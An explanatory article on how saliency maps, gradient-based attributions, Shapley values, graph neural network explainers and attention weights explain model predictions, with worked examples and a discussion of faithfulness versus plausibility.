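# Saliency maps, attention weights and graph explainers: how explanations of image, text and graph models work, fail and are tested

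## What an explanation of an image, a text or a graph consists of

Input attribution techniques explain a single prediction of a neural network by marking the parts of the input that influenced it, such as pixels of a photograph, words of a review, or atoms and bonds of a molecule. There are three main families. A saliency map gives every part of the input a score, usually from the gradient of the model's output, which measures how fast the output changes as that part changes. Attention weights are numbers that many models already compute when processing text. Each weight sets how much one element draws on another, and people use the weights to judge which words influenced the prediction. Graph explainers search a network of nodes and edges for the small part that drove the prediction. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, compared the three, one for each kind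 of data, and argued that they had run into the same obstacles.

A clinician might use such an explanation to check whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer might use one to find the spurious cue behind an error (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). If the explanation misrepresents the model, the clinician will assess the wrong evidence and the developer will investigate the wrong cue.

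### Three kinds of input and their models

A computer represents a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A 224 × 224 image, a common size for classifiers, has 50,176 pixels. For most of the 2010s, the standard image model was the convolutional network, in which each layer computes a new value at every position from a small neighbourhood of values around that position in the previous layer.

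*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which drops most of that. It cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into square patches of side $P$, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches, and processes them as a language model processes words. With 16-pixel patches, a 224 × 224 image becomes 196 patches. Every patch can draw on every other patch from the first layer on, so the model has to learn from data which patches lie next to each other. When trained on ImageNet alone (1.3 million images), it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size, but it matched or beat them when trained on 14 to 300 million images.

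According to *ViT-5* (2026), the whole field then shifted towards transformers. *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026) reports that newer convolutional designs recovered much of the advantage and that hybrids combine the two, so the shift was not complete. The best-known saliency map methods date from 2014 to 2017, before the vision transformer existed.

The input to a text model is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is again usually a transformer, which turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. Attention weights set how much the other tokens' lists contribute to each revision.

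A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. Both nodes and edges can have features, which are numbers that describe them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds; in a social network, the nodes are people and the edges are their ties. *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues, 2021) sorts prediction tasks by whether the label applies to the whole graph (does this molecule bind to a receptor?), a single node (which side does this member of a karate club take after the club splits?) or an edge (are these two nodes connected?).

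The nodes of a graph have no natural order and no fixed number of neighbours. A graph is usually written as an adjacency matrix, with a row and a column for each node and a 1 wherever an edge exists. Renumbering the nodes changes the matrix but not the graph, so a graph neural network (GNN) has to make the same prediction for every numbering.

It manages this through message passing. In the general form that Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, wrote down, each node $v$ holds a state $h_v$, which starts out as its features. One round then consists of two steps:

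$$m_v = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_w, e_{vw}), \qquad h_v^{\text{new}} = U(h_v, m_v)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours and $e_{vw}$ holds the features of the edge between $v$ and $w$. The function $M$ computes a message from each neighbour, and $U$ uses the sum of the messages, which does not depend on their order, to update $v$'s state. Each state is a long list of numbers. After the last round, a readout function combines all the states into a prediction for the graph. Training sets all three functions.

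A toy version has four nodes with edges A–B, A–C, B–C and C–D, and each node holds a single number. Each message is the neighbour's current number, and the update adds the messages to the node's own number.

| Node | Neighbours | Number at the start | Sum of messages | Number after one round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B, C | 1 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 3 |
| B | A, C | 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 |
| C | A, B, D | 0 | 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 | 8 |
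| D | C | 5 | 0 | 5 |

After one round, D's 5 has reached C but not A. A second round takes A to 3 + 3 + 8 = 14, which includes D's number by way of C. Each further round carries each number one edge further. The neighbourhood that feeds into a node fully determines its prediction, so an explanation never has to go outside that neighbourhood. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) used this observation to build the first explainer made specifically for GNNs.

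### Scores, thresholds and masks

An explanation unit is any part of the input that receives a score: a pixel or patch in an image, a token in a text, or a node, edge or subgraph in a graph. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, describe all these kinds of explanation with two functions. The score function rates each unit's importance, and the second function turns the scores into a mask $\mathbf{m}$, with a 1 for each unit to keep and a 0 for each unit to drop. The explanation is $\mathbf{x} \odot \mathbf{m}$, the input $\mathbf{x}$ multiplied unit by unit by the mask, and its size is the number of ones in the mask. The mask can keep every unit that scores above a threshold or a fixed number of top-scoring units. Some graph explainers instead learn mask values between 0 and 1 directly, then drop the units with low values.

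The second step can change the explanation. Suppose a model classifies the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb" as positive, and a method gives "superb" a score of 0.6, "acting" 0.2, "drags" −0.4 and the other words roughly zero. Keeping the two highest scores highlights "acting" and "superb". Keeping the two largest regardless of sign highlights "drags" and "superb", and keeping only scores above 0.5 highlights just "superb". Zheng and colleagues point out that without a known correct explanation there is no way to know what fraction of the input to keep, and that the choice affects how well a method scores in tests. People can also produce such highlights. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models, contains datasets for sentiment analysis and other tasks in which human annotators marked the snippets that support each label.

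For a photograph, the scores are usually shown as a heatmap, a coloured overlay with one value per pixel. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, computed heatmaps for pictures of horses from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images. When a deep neural network classified such a picture correctly, the heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider.

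For a molecule, the explanation is a marked group of atoms and bonds. Ying and colleagues trained a GNN on MUTAG, a set of 4,337 molecules, each labeled by whether it causes mutations in a species of *Salmonella*. In the example they show, their explainer marked a ring of carbon atoms and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂.

### How pixels, words and edges differ

A single pixel means nothing on its own, so a heatmap is readable only when many high scores fall close together and the viewer recognises a shape under them. The explanation therefore depends partly on the viewer's interpretation. A text has fewer words than an image has pixels, and a highlighted word such as "superb" means something by itself, although a "not" in front of it would reverse the meaning.

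The kinds of unit also differ in how they are removed. Zheng and colleagues describe the common practice of setting a pixel to black in an image or replacing a token with a neutral mask token in a text. Both leave the rest of the input in place, whereas deleting an edge from a graph changes the routes along which information travels. In the four-node example, deleting the edge A–C and running two rounds again leaves A at 6 instead of 14, although the nodes' starting numbers are unchanged. D's 5 no longer reaches A within two rounds, because its shortest path now runs through both C and B and takes three.

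Edges are also discrete, since a bond is either present or absent, whereas a pixel can be made slightly darker. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) note in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* that image methods which adjust the input in small steps therefore do not carry over to the adjacency matrix. Fractional edge masks raise a similar problem because they give the GNN a kind of edge that real graphs do not contain. Scoring edges one at a time also misses how they interact. Ying and colleagues give the case of an edge that matters only when a second path exists to close a cycle. Neither path means much alone, so no sum of separate scores captures their combined effect.

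An explanation of a graph model's prediction also needs node features. Ying and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical social network in which a GNN predicts that a person will take up basketball. A useful explanation names a group of friends (structure) and says that these friends enjoy ball games (features). Neither is enough alone, so their explainer returns a small subgraph and a short list of node features. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) likewise recommends considering node attributes and connections together. Showing both to a person is harder, because a drawing of a graph can't display a 128-number feature vector at each node. For this reason, when *GnnXemplar* (2025) compared drawn subgraphs with written rules in a user survey, it left feature information out of the rules to keep the comparison fair.

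Explanations of graphs also take more expertise to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a heatmap covers a horse, but it takes a chemist to judge whether it makes sense to mark NO₂. Yuan and colleagues observe that in parts of chemistry and biology, even experts do not know the right answer.

### Post-hoc explanations and self-explaining models

The horse heatmap and the marked molecule are both post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method was applied after the model was trained. A self-explaining model instead selects part of the input and then predicts from that part, so the selection is also the explanation. For the review, one component might select "acting" and "superb", and a second would classify the review from those two words.

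This design is appealing because whatever the first component drops cannot reach the second one directly. But the first component reads the whole review, and how it chooses what to keep is as opaque as any other neural network. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) advise testing claims that a method is "inherently interpretable" by the same standards as post-hoc methods. Their example is attention, which researchers had regarded as inherently interpretable until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on it.

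### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Earlier work had often confused the two. Recent definitions keep the distinction but differ on what an explanation has to be faithful to. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) refers to the model's underlying reasoning process, whereas Shanklin and colleagues ask only that an explanation represent the model's behaviour on a particular input. Faithfulness to behaviour is easier to check, since anyone can change an input and record the output.

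The horse pictures show that an explanation can be implausible and still be right about the model. Besides the deep network, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an older type of classifier, built on a statistical summary of image features known as Fisher vectors. It too had excellent accuracy on horses, but its heatmap was concentrated on a small source tag in the lower left corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection carried such a tag, and nobody had noticed. A user judging by plausibility would reject this heatmap as a faulty explanation, but it correctly showed what the classifier relied on. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's support for "horse" dropped sharply, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer switched from "car" to "horse". *Towards Explainable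 Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists other classifiers with the same weakness, which recognised boats by water, trains by rails, and wolves (as opposed to huskies) by snow.

The deep network also had a flaw. It identified aeroplanes partly by the padding added to image borders to make pictures square. Its heatmaps looked sensible, and people who inspected them by hand missed the problem. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it only when they clustered the heatmaps by computer.

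Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the highlights that look more plausible and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. That may be good enough for a user who only wants to know when to trust the model. But if a judge reads a prediction of reoffending and believes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) also raises the concern that false beliefs may spread among users.

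The marked molecule is a less clear case. Ying and colleagues count the NH₂ and NO₂ groups as a correct explanation because chemists know those groups to be mutagenic. This match is good evidence that the explanation is plausible, but it shows less about the GNN, which could have reached its accuracy through another pattern that tends to accompany those groups, much as the source tag accompanied horses. Jacovi and Goldberg would not accept the match as a test of faithfulness. They argue that human judgement and human-made labels cannot provide one, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

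Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody can observe a model's reasoning process directly. Every test is a proxy that rests on some assumption about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any explanation could be completely faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs, and left how to measure this as an open challenge.

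## Gradient scores for pixels, words and edges

Training a neural network involves repeatedly computing how its error changes with each weight. The same calculation can continue back to the input, so gradient scores take little computation. The simplest needs one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. Methods built on the gradient differ enough to change which part of an input looks important.

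### From a slope to a share of the prediction

Let $f(x)$ be the model's score for one class, such as "horse", and let $x_i$ be one number in the input. The plain gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied to image classifiers in 2013, is the slope of the output in the direction of that number:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A pixel's gradient is the slope of the model's score with respect to that pixel's value. If the slope is 3, making the pixel 0.01 brighter raises the score by about 0.03. Many saliency maps show only the slope's size, not its sign. Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$, to estimate the pixel's total contribution. These estimates are guaranteed to add up to the full prediction only if the model is linear.

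Both scores can miss an input that matters. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.993, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened. This flattening is called saturation, and it is common in networks that make high-confidence predictions.

Noise is a separate problem. In deep networks the slopes can differ wildly between two inputs that look identical. SmoothGrad makes $N$ copies of the input, adds random noise $\varepsilon_n$ to each copy, and averages the gradients:

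$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_n)}{\partial x_i}$$

More noise gives a steadier map, but the map then describes a wider region around the input and says less about the input itself.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with saturation by starting somewhere else. The user picks a baseline input $x'$ that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and collects the slopes on the way:

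$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In practice this means computing the gradient at about 20 to 300 points along the line, averaging the gradients, and multiplying the average by the distance travelled. In the saturated example, with a baseline of 0, the score is 0.993, which is the entire rise. By the chain rule, the slopes along any path add up to the total change in $f$, so the scores of all the units always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

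Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks. It explains the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. For each map $A^k$, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all $Z$ positions in the grid, and it uses that average as the map's weight:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

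It then stretches the result $L$ to the size of the picture. The heatmap is smooth and easy to read, but it is coarse, and its values do not add up to the prediction.

Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output $f(x)$ backward through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its share, called its "relevance", among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed to its value. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, down to the input. Practitioners choose among several rules for the division and often use different ones in different layers. Sarpong and Commey note that for a ReLU network with no constant terms, one standard rule gives exactly the same scores as gradient times input.

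Other methods make larger changes to the backward pass. Guided backpropagation, for example, sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, and its maps look much the same when the network's trained weights are replaced with random ones.

### Tokens and edges

A token's embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the gradient has a slope for each one. Highlighting a word requires combining these slopes into a single number, as does highlighting a colour pixel, which has three slopes. One option is the norm, or length, of the gradient vector, which is never negative. The other is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which is gradient times input summed over all the entries and can be positive or negative.

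Scoring words by the norm of the gradient or by its dot product with the embedding can produce opposite rankings. Suppose embeddings had two numbers, and "superb" had the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.3, 0.5), while "drags" had (1, 1) and (−0.2, −0.1). The norms are 0.58 and 0.22, so "superb" looks more than twice as important. The dot products are 0.1 and −0.3, so "drags" has the score with the larger magnitude, and it counts against the positive label. The norm measures how sensitive the output is to any change in the embedding, whereas the dot product estimates what the word adds to the output. Researchers have compared the two scores by planting words that are known to decide the label.

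For an edge, the usual device is to give every edge a weight $\omega_{ij}$ in the adjacency matrix, set it to 1, and take the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. He and Mishne (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, compare this with simply deleting the edge and recording the change. The four-node graph from the previous section shows how the two can differ. Its edges are A–B, A–C, B–C and C–D, its starting numbers are 1, 2, 0 and 5, and after two rounds of messages node A holds 14. With one weight per edge, A's final number is

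$$1 + 4\omega_{AB} + \omega_{AB}^2 + \omega_{AC}^2 + 2\,\omega_{AC}\,\omega_{BC} + 5\,\omega_{AC}\,\omega_{CD}$$

| Edge | Gradient | Loss when the edge is deleted | Integrated Gradients from a graph without edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A–B | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| A–C | 9 | 8 | 4.5 |
| B–C | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C–D | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |

The gradient for A–C is 9, although deleting the edge lowers A's value by only 8. A's own 1 travels to C and back along this edge, and the gradient counts that trip twice. He and Mishne prove that the mismatch disappears in a linear GNN if each round of messages has its own copy of the edge weight. They also show that GNNExplainer's learned masks largely follow the sign of these gradients. Integrated Gradients ranks A–B first instead of A–C. D's 5 must cross both C–D and A–C to reach A, so Integrated Gradients splits it between those two edges, whereas the gradient and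 the deletion test give each edge the full 5. The Integrated Gradients column sums to 13, which is 14 minus the 1 that A would hold with no edges.

The squares and products in this formula are typical. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, proved that a standard GNN with ReLU activations is locally linear in its node features, but not in its edge weights once it has more than one round of message passing. A single slope per edge therefore misses part of the change in output, even for tiny changes in the edge weights. They fitted a curved approximation with a separate term for each distance from the target node. On Cora, a citation network of scientific papers, they deleted edges at random and measured the mean squared gap between the predicted and actual change in output. The gap was 0.38 for the plain gradient and 0.06 for the curved approximation.

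### What counts as nothing

Integrated Gradients needs a baseline, and choosing one raises different difficulties for each kind of data. For images, the usual default is black. The formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero wherever the image is black, so a black cat's fur would get no score however much the model relied on it. The average ImageNet image is a uniform grey, so using it as the baseline gives pixels of that grey a score of zero instead. Other options are to use a blurred copy of the image, which keeps its colours but removes detail, or to average the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data. Sarpong and Commey consider black almost always wrong for images. They also argue that no baseline is correct in itself, because each one sets up a different comparison.

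In text, an all-zero embedding may not correspond to any word. A special token, such as the mask token or the end-of-text marker, can serve as the baseline instead. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses the end-of-text marker. Even with a sensible baseline, the straight line from it to "superb" passes through embeddings that belong to no word, whereas a black picture that gradually brightens is still a picture. Training has not determined how the model behaves at those embeddings.

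For graphs, the obvious baseline is the set of nodes without edges. Wang and colleagues tested it on Cora and on BA-Shapes, an artificial graph with small house-shaped patterns attached. They changed each edge weight at random by up to 0.5 and again measured the squared gap between predicted and actual changes. On Cora, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.21 with the empty baseline and 0.004 with a random adjacency matrix. On BA-Shapes, the errors were 1.59 and 0.29. Their explanation is that a graph without edges is too unlike the graphs the model normally processes.

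The plain gradient did better still, at 0.0007 and 0.19. But this test uses only inputs near the original graph, the region the plain gradient describes, so it shows little about how well either method explains the whole prediction. When Wang and colleagues deleted edges of BA-Shapes outright, the gradient did worse than Integrated Gradients with a random baseline (1.57 against 1.48).

### When either of two cues is enough

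Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and either one would be enough for the label "dog". Or a review contains "superb" and "brilliant", or a molecule has two toxic groups, and again one would do. A simple model of all three cases is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

where each input is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent. With both present, the sum is 2 and the output is capped at 1. A slight weakening of either cue changes nothing, so both gradients are 0. Removing one cue entirely also changes nothing, because $f(0,1) = 1$. Both of these methods give a score of zero to the only evidence in the input.

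Integrated Gradients with the baseline (0, 0) follows the line where both inputs equal $\alpha$. The output rises until $\alpha = 0.5$ and then stays flat, so the slope for each input is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. This gives each cue a score of 0.5.

Shapley values reach the same result by a different route. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group of players fairly. Applied to a model, the method adds the units one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output rises when unit $i$ arrives:

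$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \Big[ v(\text{units before } i, \text{ and } i) - v(\text{units before } i) \Big]$$

Here $d$ is the number of units and $v$ is the model's output when only the listed units are present. In the example, whichever cue is added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.5. Shapley values are also complete, but calculating them exactly requires an output for each of the $2^d$ subsets, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 units. KernelSHAP, a popular approximation, samples subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs.

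Defining $v$ raises the baseline problem again, because a model cannot run on a partial input. One solution replaces the missing units with baseline values. Another averages the model's output over realistic inputs that contain the remaining units. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two are guaranteed to give the same result only when the units are statistically independent, which neighbouring pixels and words are not.

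It helps to set the example beside its opposite, $f = x_1 x_2$, where the model needs both cues.

| Method | Either cue is enough | Both cues are needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Removing one unit | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The removal score shows whether the prediction would change if one cue were removed, and the gradient shows the effect of a very small change to a cue. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide the difference in prediction between this input and an empty one among the input's parts. Each score misleads when it is used to answer a question that calls for a different one. A chemist trying to make the molecule safe has to remove both groups, which no list with one number per group can convey. The chemist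 might wrongly conclude from the zeros that neither group matters, or from the 0.5s that removing one group would halve the toxicity.

### One frame for many methods

Sarpong and Commey trace disagreements like these to five choices: what it means for a unit to be absent, the baseline, the path from baseline to input, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity passes back through the layers. They argue that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the model only if both methods make the same choices, and otherwise just reflects the different choices.

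*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods all fit a simple linear function to the model over some neighbourhood of altered inputs. For SmoothGrad, the neighbourhood is the input plus random noise, and for the plain gradient, that noise shrinks to zero. For Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, it is the input multiplied by a random factor between 0 and 1, and for gradient times input, that factor stays close to 1. Single-unit removal switches units off one at a time, and KernelSHAP switches them off in groups. Grad-CAM does not fit the scheme. In the two-dogs example, the best linear approximation very close to (1, 1) has a slope of 0, while the best one along the whole line from (0, 0) has a slope of 0.5 for each dog, and both are accurate over their own neighbourhoods.

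So no method is best everywhere. Han and colleagues prove that for any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as the distance between the model and the closest linear function. They illustrated this with a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They changed the features that each method ranked as least important and scored the method by how little the prediction moved. Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and the removal methods did best when those features were set to zero, but SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when random noise was added instead. The choice of test therefore largely determines which method scores best.

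Han and colleagues advise matching the neighbourhood to the data, with noise for continuous inputs such as pixel values and masks for inputs that are either on or off. They found none of the eight methods suitable for inputs with several discrete values, such as which word stands at a given position. He and Mishne report that plain gradients have consistently done well in comparisons of graph explainers, often better than more elaborate methods. By Han and colleagues' reasoning, gradients should be a poor guide to edges, which are either present or absent, but their own experiments used only tables of numbers and so do not settle the matter for graphs.

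### What complete scores cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a stronger negative result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). It applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

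They imagine a user who wants to know how the model behaves when one feature changes a little, for instance whether raising it would increase the output or reduce it. The user may apply any rule at all to the scores. Let $p$ be the rule's guaranteed rate of correct answers when the output really increases, and $q$ its guaranteed rate when the output really decreases. The theorem states that

$$p + q \le 1$$

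Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "increases" achieves 1 + 0, so without further assumptions the scores are not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

A single pixel is enough to illustrate the argument. Let its brightness be 0.5 and let the baseline be black, 0. In model A, the output equals the brightness. In model B, the output rises from 0 to 0.6 at a brightness of 0.4, then falls, passing through 0.5 at a brightness of 0.5. If the output depends only on this pixel, completeness requires its score to be $f(0.5) - f(0)$, which is 0.5 in both models. But brightening the pixel slightly raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. The general proof applies the same idea to any pair of behaviours near the input. Both are kept as they are there, and the function is changed further away until the two scores match.

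The theorem assumes that features can vary around their present value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range that interests the user. It also assumes that the models under consideration are flexible enough to bend in this way, as ordinary ReLU networks are. Bilodeau and colleagues treat continuous features and say the proof extends to discrete ones with more than a few values, but an edge that is simply present or absent falls outside the theorem. Similar caution still applies, because a Shapley value of 0.5 in the two-cue table is compatible with a removal effect of either 0 or 1.

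A worst-case theorem may not describe typical trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tried to predict from the scores whether to raise or lower a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to it. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the standard implementation of Shapley values, were close to chance almost everywhere. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and a related method, LIME, sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was near chance. The image result is weaker evidence against heatmaps than it may seem, because the test concerned single pixels and people read heatmaps by region. Bilodeau and colleagues did not test text or graphs.

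The scores still reveal how a linear model behaves. For other models, the plain gradient perfectly captures the effect of a sufficiently small change to one feature, which reverses the usual view that Integrated Gradients improves on it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses learning theory to reach a similar conclusion, that such explanations are informative about a model only if one can assume that the model is simple or robust.

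Users can also query the model directly instead of relying on scores. For example, they can test whether a classifier reacts to a watermark by changing the watermark many times and looking at the outputs. For a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries detect a dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this method is practical for testing a specific suspicion but not for a general search.

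### Chaining scores through generated text

The methods so far explain one output at a time. A language model that writes out its reasoning makes a new prediction for every token, and later tokens depend on earlier ones. The usual approach computes scores for each token of the answer, keeps only the scores assigned to the prompt, and adds them up. If the model worked out an intermediate result and then used it, the part of the prompt that led to that result gets too low a score.

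Walker and Ewetz fix this with a method they call CAGE. It takes any existing scoring method and applies it to every generated token or sentence, with everything before it as the input. It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1. The result is a graph in which each piece of text points to whatever follows from it. Finally, CAGE multiplies the scores along every route from the prompt to the answer and adds up the routes. With the scores in a matrix $A$, the total is

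$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $A^2$ covers routes with one intermediate step, $A^3$ routes with two, and so on.

For example, an answer might have direct scores of 0.2 for the first sentence of the prompt, 0.3 for the second, and 0.5 for an intermediate step. If that step has scores of 0.9 for the first sentence and 0.1 for the second, the first sentence's total is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65 and the second's is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. Direct scores alone would have ranked the second sentence higher.

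Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic word problems and measured the fraction of the original sentences that received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE improved this coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. Most of the gain came from scoring methods that replace parts of the text. With Integrated Gradients as the starting point, coverage rose on two models (from 0.55 to 0.64 on the smallest Llama) and fell slightly on the other two. The measure is higher when credit is spread evenly, which assumes that the model used every sentence about equally.

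Removal tests delete the highest-scoring sentences first and track how fast the answer's probability falls. They do not require the same assumption about equal use. CAGE won all 80 comparisons in these tests, but its average gains were smaller, at 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on two other datasets. CAGE inherits the weaknesses of the scores it starts from. It also sets negative scores to zero, which discards any sentence that counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz accept that loss because negative scores made the chained totals unstable.

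## Attention weights as explanations

A model with attention computes its attention weights while making the prediction, whereas a gradient score takes an extra backward pass. Each word gets one non-negative weight, and the weights add up to 1. They look like a finished explanation when shown as a heatmap over the sentence.

### How a model computes the weights

When an attention step revises the state of one element, such as a word, that element supplies a query $q$, and every element $j$ that it can draw on supplies a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. All three are lists of numbers that the model calculates from the elements' current states. The model compares the query with each key to get a score, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and adds up the values in proportion to the weights:

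$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}, \qquad o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each key. The exponential exaggerates differences, so an element whose score is 2 higher than another's gets more than seven times the weight. Older text classifiers calculated the scores with a small neural network and used each word's state as both key and value, but the other two steps were the same.

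An element's influence depends on both its attention weight and the value that the weight multiplies. An element with a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum, but a large weight does not guarantee a large influence. Suppose the model draws on two words of the earlier film review, and the rest of the model simply adds up their contributions to the "positive" score.

| Word | Score | Weight | Effect at full weight | Contribution |
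| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| acting | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| superb | 0 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |

A heatmap of the weights would show "acting" as more than twice as important as "superb", although "superb" contributes almost nine times as much. The weights also have no sign, so if "drags" had a weight of 0.7, the heatmap would look the same whether the word raised or lowered the score.

### The debate over text classifiers

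Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the common reading of attention weights. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and gives each word a state that can depend on the whole text. A single attention layer combined these states into a prediction. They trained the model on ten datasets, including film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge summaries and questions about short stories.

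If attention weights showed importance, they should rank words roughly as other measures do. Jain and Wallace compared them with gradients and with the change in output after deleting each word. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. With an LSTM encoder, the average correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08, on one class of a newsgroup dataset, to 0.47, and was 0.37 on IMDb film reviews. With a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. This contrast is the most informative result because it traces the low correlations to the LSTM, which mixes information from neighbouring words into each word's state. The attention weight applies to that state, so the heatmap assigns to one word information that came from others. Agreement between methods is an unreliable test, and Jain and Wallace did not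 treat gradients as the truth, but deletion and gradients mostly agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

Their second experiment drew more criticism. They froze a trained model, replaced its attention weights on a given text, and checked whether the prediction changed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 of its original value. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitutes highlighted "was", yet the model gave the same answer. For many texts, they found substitutes that differed from the originals by almost as much as possible. The exception was detecting diabetes in discharge summaries. When the model had found the disease, different weights did change the answer, probably because a handful of words were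 strong evidence of diabetes.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but thought that the second experiment proved too little. A two-class prediction is a single number, and an average IMDb review has 179 words, so many ways of weighting the 179 states must give the same prediction. Jain and Wallace had also searched for substitute weights separately for each text, with the rest of the network frozen, so they had not shown that any one trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of a second explanation does not make the first one false.

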